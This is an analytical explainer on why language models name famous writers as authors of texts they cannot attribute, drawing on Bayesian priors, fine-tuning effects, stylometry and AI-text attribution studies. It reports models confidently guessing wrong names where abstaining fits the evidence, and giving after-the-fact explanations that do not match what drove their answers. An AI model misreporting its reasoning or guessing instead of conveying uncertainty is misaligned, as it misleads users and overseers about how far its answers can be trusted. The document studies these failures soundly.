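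This is the clearest evidence against the claim, but it applies only partly to chatbots. Hicke and Mimno gave the models equal amounts of each novelist's work, which removed the imbalance that might push a chatbot towards famous names. They also asked one of the models, Llama 3, to name the authors without fine-tuning. It was right on 88% of the sentences by Dickens but only 1% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling novelist whom few people read today. Counting the writers it named instead of Corelli would test the claim directly, but Hicke and Mimno compared fame only with its correct answers.

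Gissing's case shows that a model's wrong answers can often name the same person for reasons other than fame. So the five answers of "Scott Alexander" in Dynomight's test do not by themselves show that the models named him because he is famous.

### Famous papers and invented co-authors

*Citing Less Critically* (2026) uses citation counts to compare the fame of the papers that models and humans cite. Models filled in references for scientific papers. Depending on the model and the purpose of the citation, the papers they chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those that human authors chose for the same purpose. The overall ratio was about 3.6 for GPT-5.1 and 4.5 for a DeepSeek model. The preference for highly cited papers was strongest when the reference had to support a claim.

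*Who Gets Cited* (2025) summarises earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues with a similar result. When models generated reference lists, they strongly favoured highly cited papers, as well as papers that were recent, had short titles or came from prestigious journals and conferences.

*The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024) disagrees, concluding that models have no extra preference for highly cited work. It reports that the papers models recommended had fewer citations on average than the classic papers it compared them with. That comparison may explain part of the disagreement, since classic papers tend to have many citations. The experiment with missing references seems more relevant here because it compared the models' choices with the references people had chosen in the same kind of place.

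Even so, choosing a reference is different from naming an author. Several papers may support the same sentence, and citing the best known is often reasonable, but an unsigned essay usually has only one author. The citation results show that models tend to choose well-known papers when many would fit. A model that doesn't recognise an author may be in a similar position, with many plausible names and little basis for choosing between them.

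A different experiment suggests that many wrong names may not be famous. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked for the authors. On papers with at most two citations, all three models had error rates above 98%, counting both wrong and missing names. The prompt required a list of names and did not include "unknown" as an option.

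The models often gave too many names, averaging 2.5 for single-author papers, of which 2.3 were wrong. Zhong and colleagues did not measure the fame of these wrong names, but they estimated their ethnic mix, which closely matched that of real academics. For example, 17.3% of the wrong names were Chinese, compared with 16.2% of the names in the data. The models could have produced this match by mostly inventing ordinary-sounding researchers or by naming real ones, famous or not. Any count of famous wrong names therefore needs a category for people who do not exist.

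### The newest models

Most of these results come from models that newer ones outperform. For the strongest models of late 2026, Desai and colleagues provide by far the largest set of author guesses, but their main results do not show how famous the wrong names were. Fable 5.2's wrong answers about Reddit comments varied too much between runs for it to have had one default name, but it could have been switching between several prominent users of the same forum.

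Desai and colleagues measured something closer to the famous-name error. They had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the model that wrote each text. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each of the five named the right company.

| Model asked | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from the other eight companies |
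|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic, whatever the text. The other three models recognised the big companies' texts almost perfectly, but often attributed those of lesser-known companies to Claude or GPT.

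Some of those wrong answers may reflect a real resemblance, because several companies have reportedly trained their models on text from Claude or GPT. Desai and colleagues checked this by looking at the reasons the detectors gave. For two of the misattributed models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors cited the dry wit they also found in Claude's own writing. For most of the other open-model texts attributed to Claude, the detectors cited few of the traits that distinguish its writing. Desai and colleagues conclude that in those cases the detectors had not recognised the writer and defaulted to a familiar company.

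So the strongest current models do fall back on well-known names, at least for AI-written texts. But those texts have only a few dozen plausible sources, and three companies account for many of them. An unsigned human essay could be by any of millions of people, so a wrong answer could much more easily be an obscure or invented name.

When a late-2026 model wrongly names a real person as the author of a text by an obscure human writer, that person is very likely to be better known than the writer. This is a weak claim, because it would usually hold even if the model chose at random from the names it knows. It is more likely than not that models also favour the most famous of the plausible authors, given how they choose references and misattribute AI-written texts, but nobody has measured how often they do. The informal tests cannot provide a figure because they use few texts, mostly by well-known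 writers whom the best models now tend to recognise. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, identified all five of Piper's texts in April 2026.

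## How does a popularity prior turn into a famous name?

Before a model takes the text into account, every name has some probability, and names that are common in the training data start with more. This starting probability is the popularity prior. Even a small, accurate prior can lead a model to give the same famous name for text after text, as a made-up example shows.

### An essayist with 2% of the essays

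Suppose writers in a genre produce 10,000 essays a year. A famous essayist writes 200 of them, or 2%, and 9,800 unknown writers write one each. Someone finds an unsigned essay that fits the famous essayist twice as well as it fits an average writer in the genre. If we set the average writer's likelihood at 1, the essayist's is 2.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
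| Famous essayist | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| Each unknown writer | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| All 9,800 unknown writers | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 96.1% |

The essayist's product and the unknown writers' combined product add up to 1.02, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The essayist is 400 times as probable as any other single person and is therefore the best single guess, even though that guess will be wrong 96% of the time.

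The prior is correct here because the essayist writes 2% of the essays. The evidence from the text is also sound. The problem is that the most probable answer, "one of the unknown writers", isn't a name.

An unknown writer could be a more probable author than the essayist if the essay fitted that writer's style more than 400 times as well as it fitted the average writer's. A long text by a distinctive writer can provide evidence that strong. But a model can only calculate this fit if it has learned how that writer writes. If its training data contained none of the writer's work, it can do no better than treat them as average.

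### Giving only the top name

If a model always gives its most probable name, a 2% prior can be enough to make one name nearly all of its answers. Suppose the model reads all 10,000 essays and can't tell the unknown writers apart. It names the essayist for every essay except those that fit the essayist less than one two-hundredth as well as they fit the average writer. If there are few of those, the essayist gets credit for almost all the essays after writing 2% of them.

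A model could instead pick names at random in proportion to their probabilities. For the unsigned essay above, it would then name the famous essayist about 4% of the time, but it would be right only 0.16% of the time, compared with 3.9% if it always gave the top name. So a developer who wants the highest accuracy has a reason to prefer the top name, even though this concentrates the mistakes on famous authors.

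Chatbots often work somewhere between these extremes. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the system favours the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the system uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Berman and colleagues used 0.7 in their quotation tests, to reflect realistic use. If a model picked a whole name in one step, a temperature of 0.7 would raise the essayist's chance of being named from 3.9% to about 35%, and 0.5 would raise it to 94%. Real models generate names in pieces, which changes these figures. A first name shared by hundreds of unknown writers could even be more probable than the essayist's.

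### Failing to recognise a famous writer is evidence

The calculation so far leaves out whether the model recognises the text, which is useful evidence. If the essayist is famous, the model was probably trained on a lot of their work and would usually recognise it. Suppose it would clearly recognise 90% of the essayist's real essays, and it shows no recognition of this text.

If the essayist wrote the text, there was only a 10% chance that the model would not recognise the essayist. If an unknown writer wrote it, that result was almost certain. So the essayist's product falls from 0.04 to 0.004, while the unknown writers' combined product stays at 0.98. The probability that the essayist wrote the text falls from 3.9% to about 0.4%.

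No published study appears to make or test this argument for language models. It follows from Bayes' rule, and its figures are invented, but 90% is a realistic recognition rate for the best current models and the best-known writers. Fable 5.2 named the author of every new story by writers with more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings. Disguising the style lowers the rate only a little for such writers. When Desai and colleagues had another model paraphrase 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 knew very well, Opus 5.5 still named an average of 27.5 authors correctly, down from 32. Even at that 81% rate, a failure to recognize the author would reduce the probability that the essayist wrote the text to about 0.8%.

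When a model doesn't recognize a text, that is almost no evidence against an obscure writer, because the model wouldn't have recognized that writer's work anyway. The model should therefore lower its estimate for the famous candidates and raise it for everyone else.

This doesn't give the model a better guess, though. At 0.4%, the essayist is still 40 times as probable as any one of the unknown writers. The model would have to recognise more than 99.75% of the essayist's work for failed recognition to move the essayist out of first place. So a model that always gives its most probable name will still name the essayist when recognition fails, and will be wrong more than 99% of the time. Failed recognition is therefore a reason to abstain or report very low confidence.

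It also has a weak point, because the likeness and the failed recognition come from the same text. An essay that fits the essayist only twice as well as it fits the average writer would be untypical of the essayist, and the model might miss more essays like that. If it missed half of them, the essayist's probability would fall only to 2%. The 90% recognition rate must also apply to the kind of text in question. A model that recognises a novelist's stories might not recognise a two-line email by the same person.

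### What raises a name's prior?

At least three things could make a name more probable before a model processes the text: how often people mention the name, how much text appears under it, and how often it appears as the answer to "who wrote this?" These can differ a lot. People still mention George Orwell often, but he is dead, so a prior based on mentions would make him far too probable as the author of a new unsigned essay. A sensible prior for that essay would depend on how much each person is writing now.

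Nobody seems to have separated these three influences in a chat model. In Hicke and Mimno's experiment, T5 made more wrong attributions to playwrights with more plays, but each play supplied both text and correct answers, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Mentions seem to have mattered less, since T5 made fewer wrong attributions to Shakespeare than his number of plays would predict.

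Desai and colleagues have a cleaner example involving AI writers. Fable 5.2 almost always recognised texts by the big three companies' models, but it was much worse at naming the exact version, which it did for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025 and only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The detectors usually named an older model from the same company. They had recognised the company's style and then chosen a version that people had written about for longer. Part of the reason is that a model can't have read much about versions released around or after the end of its training data.

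Research on factual errors suggests how the more common name might win. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examined pairs of prompts that share most of their content but have different correct answers, one of them much more common in training. Models tended to give the common answer to both. The error rate R rose with the logarithm of P, the relative popularity of the common answer:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

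Here α and P_c are constants, so each tenfold increase in relative popularity adds the same amount to the error rate. An unsigned essay on canals shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with essays by better-known people, and only details of style may point to the real author. A model that gives too little weight to those details will name the better-known person. But the study tested facts, so its formula may not hold for authorship.

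### Sayings that drift to famous people

People also credit famous names with text by others, and models learn from these misattributions. *The Wrongly Attributed Statement (WAS)* (Robin, 2013) collects examples. Edmund Burke gets the credit for a line about evil triumphing when good men do nothing, which he never wrote. General MacArthur told West Point cadets that Plato had said "Only the dead have seen the end of war", and the Imperial War Museum has the same attribution carved on its building, but the line is by the philosopher George Santayana. At least three US presidents have repeated a remark about America's goodness and wrongly credited it to Tocqueville.

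Readers of Robin's post added more cases. Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote the line about defending to the death someone's right to speak, though most people credit Voltaire. One reader, Tim Worstall, noticed that the default name depends on the country. The English tend to credit Disraeli with the joke about lies and statistics, while Americans tend to credit Mark Twain. We would expect this if people fall back on whoever is famous where they live.

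A model that answers "Plato" for Santayana's line may be repeating the most common attribution in its training text. In that case, it has learned a false answer rather than guessed at an author it didn't recognise. Thousands of misattributed sayings in the training data might also teach a model that sayings of unknown origin usually belong to Churchill or Twain. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, but it should be stronger for one-line quotations than for essays, which rarely circulate under the wrong name.

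### From the text back to the name

The order of words in training may give famous writers another advantage. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the name came first in training, the model gave the description from the name 50% of the time but never gave the name from the description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. When the description came first, the model gave the name from the description 96.7% of the time but almost never gave the description from the name.

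Berglund and colleagues found a milder version with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They suggest that text naming the parent first is rarer.

An essay with its byline at the top puts the name first in the same way. It trains the model to predict the essay from the name, which is close to the likelihood in Bayes' rule. To answer "who wrote this?", the model must predict the name from the essay. It gets plenty of practice at this with famous writers, because quotation sites, reviews and exam papers print passages followed by the author's name. An obscure essayist's name may appear only in bylines. A model might therefore have learned how Harrow writes but still be unable to get from the canal essay to Harrow's name, and so name a better-known writer instead.

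Newer experiments confirm that the order matters and show that a change in training can reduce the problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that ordinary next-token training still produced almost no correct reversals in Gemma 3, a small model from Google. Training that sometimes hid the name and had the model fill it in raised accuracy on invented celebrities to 45%. When training never hid the name, accuracy was zero. The model also seemed to store the two directions separately, rather than as one fact it could use both ways.

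Changing the data also works. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that showing a model facts in both orders nearly eliminated the gap. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues changed the data in a different way and raised a small model's score from near zero to 50%.

The effect is much weaker in large current models, whose training data usually contains a fact in many forms. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine percentage points to two. But an obscure writer's byline may appear in only one place and one order.

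These experiments all used short facts, so applying their results to writing style is conjecture. An author's name also often appears in readers' comments below an essay, not just in the byline at the top. One experiment by Desai and colleagues comes close to testing the idea. They gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, asked it to imitate that user, and then asked it who had written the imitation. Of the 219 accounts that it had rated as familiar but had failed to identify from real comments, it named the intended user for only 9. It may not have learned how the other 210 users wrote, or it may have imitated some of them well and still been unable to get from the style to the name. A different judge, such as a stylometric program with samples of each user's real comments, could distinguish between these explanations.

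### A default learned in fine-tuning

The further training that turns a base model into a chat model could replace the popularity prior with a different one. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what models learn from questions they can't answer in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model with no useful knowledge about a question can't learn a real connection between the question and its answer, but it can still improve its score by learning which answers are common among such questions. Kang and colleagues called this a "blind guess" and proposed that models return to it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

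An experiment on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, tested this with multiple-choice questions. One version of the model was trained on data in which the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other version's training data, half of those answers were B and half were C. Both versions did well on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's answers spread out over all four letters, while the second's moved towards B and C.

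In an experiment with trivia questions, researchers changed the answers to the unfamiliar training examples to "I don't know". The model trained on these examples gave that reply more often when new questions were less familiar. Another model was trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, but spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions. How often it gave that reply didn't depend on how familiar the question was.

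The same thing could happen with authorship. Suppose a developer's fine-tuning data include 1,000 passages whose authors the model can't recognise, each with the correct name attached. If Orwell wrote 60 of them and nobody else wrote more than 10, the model can learn that Orwell is the best blind guess. People who build such data need passages with well-documented authors, so the most common answers are likely to be famous names. On this account, a name's prior depends more on how often it was the answer in fine-tuning than on how often it appears on the web.

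Kang and colleagues also trained models under two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The first also took away 3 for declining to answer, while the second gave 0 for declining. Naming the 2% essayist, with a 3.9% chance of being right, would score about −2.8 on average, which is slightly better than declining under the first scheme and much worse under the second. As expected, when questions were unfamiliar, models trained under the first scheme guessed, and those trained under the second increasingly declined.

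This is good evidence that fine-tuning can set a default, but no study appears to have repeated the experiment on a current model. The wrong answers Piper got from chat models varied with the genre, so any default must depend at least on the kind of text. Models from five companies all named Scott Alexander in Dynomight's test, which would be surprising if the default came only from each company's own fine-tuning data. The web text the models have in common is a simpler explanation, unless some of them also trained on one another's output.

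### Base and chat models on the same comments

Giving a base model and a chat model the same text can show what chat training changes. In a LessWrong discussion, the pseudonymous user janus ran the base-model half of this comparison with GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training. Janus prompted it with a comment from the discussion followed by "- comment by". For a comment by Gwern, the model gave a probability of about 92% to tokens that begin his name (84.6% for " gw" and 7.5% for " G"). For a comment by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, it gave her name about 6%.

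These probabilities show the effect of a popularity prior. Barnes's name was about 1,100 times as probable after her own comment as after Gwern's, while the main token for Gwern's name was only about 35 times as probable after his own comment as after hers. Her comment was therefore much stronger evidence for her than his was for him, but her name still wasn't the model's first choice. The model gave Gwern about 2.4% on Barnes's comment and gave Barnes about 0.005% on his, a difference of more than 400 times. Each comment is also evidence about who did not write it, so these figures aren't pure priors. But a much higher prior for Gwern was reasonable, because he had written more than 11,000 comments on the site.

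A weaker base model, davinci-002, raised the probability of each correct name only about fourfold. With so little evidence from the text, the prior would determine nearly every answer. As models get better at recognising style, the prior should matter less for writers whose work they were trained on, but it will matter as much as before for other writers.

The chat models gave a different kind of answer. Gwern reported that ChatGPT responded to his comment with a list of famous machine learning researchers, such as Ilya Sutskever, Daphne Koller and Geoffrey Hinton, most of whom write nothing like him. When another user, Arun Jose, tried both comments, ChatGPT suggested the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru for each, along with other prominent people. But chat training doesn't always lead a model to name celebrities. Claude, which is also a chat model, firmly attributed Gwern's comment to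 him. It didn't name Barnes as the author of hers, but it did name two people connected with her organisation.

The wording of the prompt may explain much of the difference. When another user repeated the test with the public chat version of GPT-4, it named Gwern in all ten attempts. Someone else got the right answer from ChatGPT on the third prompt, after asking it to complete a quotation that ended with "comment by". These results suggest that the chat model retained the connection between Gwern's style and his name, but that some prompts failed to bring it out.

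The comparison also rests on two comments and on models that are now several generations old. It sets a base model's probability for one name beside a chat model's list of several, and a list will fill with well-known people after the first guess. Dynomight's test of newer models had a similar result. A base model identified him and most of the chat models did not, but the base and chat models came mostly from different companies. Nobody appears to have compared the base and chat versions of one current model on texts by many writers, using the same prompt.

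## Does the famous guess reflect a real likeness of style?

A model might also name a famous writer because the text reads like that writer's work. Essayists imitate the essayists they admire, and people who read the same blogs and magazines pick up the same habits. Piper gave this explanation when Claude attributed her friends' messages to other members of their circle. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model would then name the famous writer because of a high likelihood rather than a high popularity prior.

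If the model names a famous writer because of a likeness in style, that writer should be closer in style to the text than the other writers the model could have named. If it names the writer because of fame, it should give much the same few names whatever the text's style. Both causes can also act together, since a model might correctly link a post to a certain circle of bloggers and then name the best-known blogger in it. To tell these cases apart, we need a measure of likeness that doesn't depend on the model.

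### Measuring likeness with Burrows' Delta

The usual measure is Burrows' Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002. It uses the most common words to measure the distance between a questioned text and each candidate's known writing. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses it to look for the novel's most likely author, and calls it a type of nearest-neighbour method because it picks the closest candidate.

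Suppose a chatbot has attributed the canal essay to a famous essayist, and we want to know whether the essay's style is closer to that person's than to Harrow's. Real studies use a hundred or more words, but three are enough to show the method.

We count how often each word appears per thousand words of each text. For each word, we calculate the average rate across a large collection of texts and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies from text to text. Subtracting the average from a text's rate and dividing by the standard deviation gives a z-score. A z-score of +1 means the word's rate in that text is one standard deviation above average. The table shows invented rates, with z-scores in brackets.

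| | "the" | "but" | "upon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Canal essay | 70 (+1.0) | 4 (−1.0) | 1.5 (+1.0) |
| Famous essayist | 68 (+0.8) | 5 (0) | 1.25 (+0.5) |
| Harrow | 50 (−1.0) | 4.5 (−0.5) | 2 (+2.0) |

Delta is the average difference between the z-scores, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Δ(Q, A) = (1/m) × Σ |z_i(Q) − z_i(A)|

Here Q is the questioned text, A is the candidate's writing, and m is the number of words compared. The famous essayist's writing differs from the canal essay by 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5, so Delta is 0.57. Harrow's writing differs from it by 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, so Delta is 1.17. The canal essay is closer to the famous essayist's writing, so the chatbot's answer would reflect a real likeness even if Harrow wrote the essay.

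Without z-scores, "the" would almost entirely determine the result, because Harrow's rate for "the" differs from the essay's by 20 words per thousand, while the rates for "upon" differ by only 0.5. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, show how to break any Delta down by word. In our example, "but" accounts for more than half of the famous essayist's distance from the essay.

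A low Delta only means that a candidate is closer than the others on the list. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) proposes converting Deltas into probabilities by giving each candidate a weight of e^(−cΔ), where c is a constant, and dividing by the total. With c set to 5, the famous essayist would get 95% and Harrow 5%, leaving no probability for anyone else. So a fair test of likeness has to include many other writers.

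Delta also ignores word order. Hicke and Mimno altered passages to find out what one of their fine-tuned models relied on. They found that word order was extremely important and that very common words mattered no more than other words. A model could therefore pick up a likeness that Delta misses.

### Why some writers attract wrong attributions

A likeness of style can lead to the same wrong name repeatedly, even when fame plays no part. In *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025) studied systems that turn each author's texts into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar writing gets similar vectors. These systems rank candidates by how similar their vectors are to the vector of the questioned text. The researchers asked whether some people keep appearing near the top for texts they didn't write.

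If the rankings were random, each of N_h candidates would appear in the top k for about k × N_q / N_h of the N_q questioned texts. This number, rounded up, is the expected count, E_k. The Misattribution Unfairness Index adds up all the appearances beyond the expected count and divides them by the largest total possible:

MAUI_k = Σ max(0, c_j − E_k) / (k × (N_q − E_k))

Here c_j is the number of times candidate j appeared in the top k. The index is 0 if no candidate appears more often than expected, and 1 if the same k candidates are in the top k every time.

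One test used 9,000 bloggers, 2,500 of whom also supplied the questioned texts. By chance, each blogger would appear in the top ten about 2.8 times, which rounds up to 3. Another test used 111,396 Reddit users and 25,000 questioned texts. The table shows the results for SBERT, a general-purpose vector model, and four vector models built to represent authorship or style.

| Vector model | Blogs: true author in top 8 | Blogs: index for top 10 | Reddit: true author in top 8 | Reddit: index for top 10 |
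|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 61% | 0.36 | 15% | 0.31 |
| LUAR | 97% | 0.26 | 82% | 0.12 |
| MPNet-AR | 96% | 0.23 | 40% | 0.17 |
| StyleDistance | 68% | 0.22 | 9% | 0.15 |
| Wegmann | 45% | 0.14 | 8% | 0.09 |

A more accurate model is not necessarily fairer. LUAR nearly always ranked the true blogger in its top eight, but 821 of the 9,000 bloggers appeared in its top ten more than twice as often as expected, one of them ten times as often. Wegmann, the least accurate model, spread its mistakes most evenly.

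Alipoormolabashi and colleagues then averaged all the authors' vectors to find the group's centre. The closer an author was to the centre, the higher the systems ranked that author, on average, across all the questioned texts. This is partly arithmetic, because if all the vectors have the same length, an author's average similarity to everyone is proportional to the author's similarity to the centre. Someone with an average style is therefore a fairly good match for everybody, unlike someone with an odd style, who matches few people well. The authors whom the systems found most easily from their own texts were further from the centre than those they struggled to find.

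If George Gissing's style was close to the average of the 27 novelists he was tested with, this would help explain why models wrongly named him so often.

The study can't show whether the authors near the centre are also the most prolific. It used exactly 16 posts or comments from each blogger and Reddit user on the candidate list, so nobody could attract wrong attributions by having more text there. The researchers also did not look into who the central authors were. Counting each person's posts in the blog collection could check this, but only among bloggers with fewer than 200 posts, because the study left out the rest.

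The finding suggests that a famous writer with a very distinctive style should be far from the centre and attract few wrong attributions of this kind. But if thousands of people imitate that style, the writer will have many close neighbours, and a system could easily attribute the imitators' texts to the writer. Nobody appears to have measured which case is more common. Chatbots also don't rank a list of vectors when they name an author, so the index only suggests how likeness of style might affect their answers.

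### Which company's model wrote this?

AI-written texts allow a better-controlled test, because researchers can have every candidate write on the same subjects. To test whether models could name the company behind an AI-written text, Desai and colleagues had 34 models write a total of 2,542 texts from shared prompts.

OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote 24% of the texts, but GPT-6.1 Sol named one of these two companies for 93% of all texts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 99%. Sol named OpenAI for 71% of the texts and was right in only 14% of those cases. Likeness of style can't explain much of this, because both models gave nearly the same answers whatever the text was like. The traits they associated with GPT didn't help identify its texts either, since both models reported those traits more often in other companies' texts than in GPT's own.

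Older models also favored famous names, even when given a list of candidates. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models texts of about 500 words and a list of the ten possible sources. The GPT and Claude families had written 40% of the texts but received 97.7% of the guesses. The models named the exact source about 10% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

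The reasoning these models wrote out suggests another possible cause. They often associated high-quality text with GPT and Claude, which they treated as the most advanced models. A chatbot that reads an accomplished story by an unknown writer might likewise name an author known for accomplished stories. The guess would then reflect the chatbot's judgement of the story's quality rather than a likeness of style, but nobody appears to have tested this with human authors.

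The three stronger models in the newer test, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, did respond to style. Desai and colleagues compared the writing models' styles using Burrows' Delta, based on the 150 most common words and 16 other features, such as dashes and sentence length. Among writing models from outside the big three companies, the more a model's style resembled Claude's rather than GPT's, the more often its texts tended to be credited to Claude. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

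Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a clear case of real likeness. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by K2.6. It never named Moonshot for K3's texts and attributed nearly all of them to Claude. K3 is also closest to a Claude model when measured by Delta. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude, a practice known as distillation. Most of the newest releases from Moonshot and three other Chinese companies were 0.21 to 0.24 away from the nearest Claude or GPT model. Two random halves of one model's own texts differ by about 0.2, so these releases are almost as close to a Claude or GPT model as a model is to itself.

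For Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model, the guess of Claude looks more like a fallback. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of K2's texts to Claude and Argon 93%, but they found far fewer of Claude's traits in them than in K3's. Fable 5.2 correctly recognised more than half of the texts by a September 2025 version of K2, so that version's style was distinguishable from Claude's.

Desai and colleagues reach two conclusions that seem to conflict. They conclude from the models' explanations that most of the open models' texts attributed to Claude were fallback, and from the stylometry that most misattributions reflect real similarities in style. Both can be partly true, because the correlation of 0.85 is about the choice between Claude and GPT. A model would also produce a high correlation if it always answered Claude or GPT when it didn't recognise a text, and picked whichever was closer in style. So the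 correlation is good evidence that likeness affects which famous name a model gives, but it can't show why the model gave a famous name at all.

These results apply only partly to human authors. An AI company can train its model directly on another model's output, which probably produces a closer likeness than a columnist gets from reading Orwell. But a model that falls back on a famous human author has hundreds of names to choose from instead of two or three, so likeness of style or subject could influence the choice more. That would fit Piper's test, in which most of the wrong names were established writers in the right genre.

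A model can also guess wrong by relying on a real feature of the text that is poor evidence of who wrote it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models could tell which model had written a piece of computer code. Their guesses followed surface cues such as the code's length and how much documentation it contained. After the researchers normalised the code to reduce such differences, a simple trained classifier still separated GPT-5's code from other models' code with 93% to 96% accuracy, so the code still contained strong evidence of its source. No language model did better than 58% on the same pairs without special training.

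### Can a model explain its own guess?

The reasons a model gives for naming an author can be poor. When Claude correctly attributed a review of the 1942 film *To Be or Not to Be* to Piper, its reason was that effective altruists (people in a charity movement that Piper has written about) famously love the film. Piper doubts that they do. ChatGPT's reason for her old college application essay was that its writer would clearly end up explaining complex policy ideas for a living. Piper thinks the models pick up tiny habits in her prose and make up the reasons afterwards.

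Desai and colleagues found that models' factual claims were usually true. They extracted claims about the outside world from the explanations that four models gave for their guesses about conference reviewers. Argon, with access to Google Search, then looked for evidence and found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess.

This contradicts Piper's experience less than it may seem to. The explanations averaged only 0.42 checkable claims each, because the models mostly described the review or speculated about the reviewer. ChatGPT's remark about Piper's essay is also speculation, so a fact check would probably have skipped it. In addition, the four models whose claims were checked included Argon but not Fable 5.2.

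More importantly, a true claim need not be the reason for a guess. If a model attributes the canal essay to George Orwell and says that Orwell valued plain English, the claim is true even if Harrow wrote the essay. The reviewer data suggest that this happens often. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made about a quarter of all the claims, but it named the right reviewer only about 5% of the time. Only 222 of the claims that Argon assessed lacked support. Even if all 222 were DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek also made about a quarter of the assessed claims, more than 1,000 of its claims were true. It must have made most of them in support of the wrong person.

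We can test a stated reason by changing the feature it mentions and seeing whether the answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this for a related task, in which models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was older than language models. The researchers then changed every year in 190 texts to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed its verdict no more often than when it read an unchanged text twice, so the dates rarely decided its answer. The dates did matter for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which changed 30 of its 190 verdicts about whether a human or an AI had come up with a text's ideas.

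Burrows' Delta doesn't have this problem, because its word-by-word breakdown is the calculation that produced the result. Nothing similar exists for a chatbot's guess about an author. Hicke and Mimno found only one earlier study of which features models use for attribution, and it relied on asking the models.

A model's explanation can still help us judge how far to trust its answer. Fable 5.2's guesses about reviewers were right less often when its explanation mentioned the general format of a review, and more often when it mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier work. An explanation that would fit almost any text of the same kind is a sign that the model may be guessing.

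### Separating likeness from fallback

An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing authors who match in style but differ in fame. Berman and colleagues matched authors by fame instead, to study race and gender.

Researchers could start with new, unsigned texts by writers the model doesn't know. For each text, they would choose two other writers of the same genre and subject, one famous and one much less so. The model must be able to recognise both from their unpublished work. Otherwise, it might pass over the less famous writer only because it never learned that writer's style. The researchers would then use both Delta and a vector model to measure how close each writer is to the text, before asking the language model who wrote it.

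| Which writer is closer to the text? | If only likeness matters, the model names | If only fame matters, the model names |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally close | each about equally often | mostly the famous writer |
| The famous writer | mostly the famous writer | mostly the famous writer |
| The less famous writer | mostly the less famous writer | mostly the famous writer |

If fame and style both affect the guess, the results would fall in between. The researchers could then measure the effect of fame by calculating how much more closely the less famous writer's style has to match the text before the model names both writers equally often.

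With no list of candidates, a model might rarely name either writer, so the experiment would need thousands of texts. A version that needs fewer texts could offer the two names along with "someone else". *Style, Not Self* recommends randomising the order of the names in such tests, in case a model tends to pick whichever comes first, and comparing the model's answers with those of simple rules based on features such as length.

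Researchers could also rewrite each text in a style less like the famous writer's while keeping its meaning. If the model names that writer just as often, the style of the original was not the reason. The subject might be the reason, so researchers should also give the model only a description of the text's genre and topic and see whom it names. No published study appears to have done any of this with human authors.

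## Why does a model give a name instead of saying it does not know?

Fame and similarity of style help explain which name a model gives, but not why it gives a name instead of saying it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucinations (plausible but false statements) on the way developers score models. The paper did not study authorship, but its argument applies easily to it.

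### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Most tests for language models have no penalty for guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave credit only for correct answers. The tenth used a language model to grade each reply from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with false statements in it.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average, which is better than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above 0.

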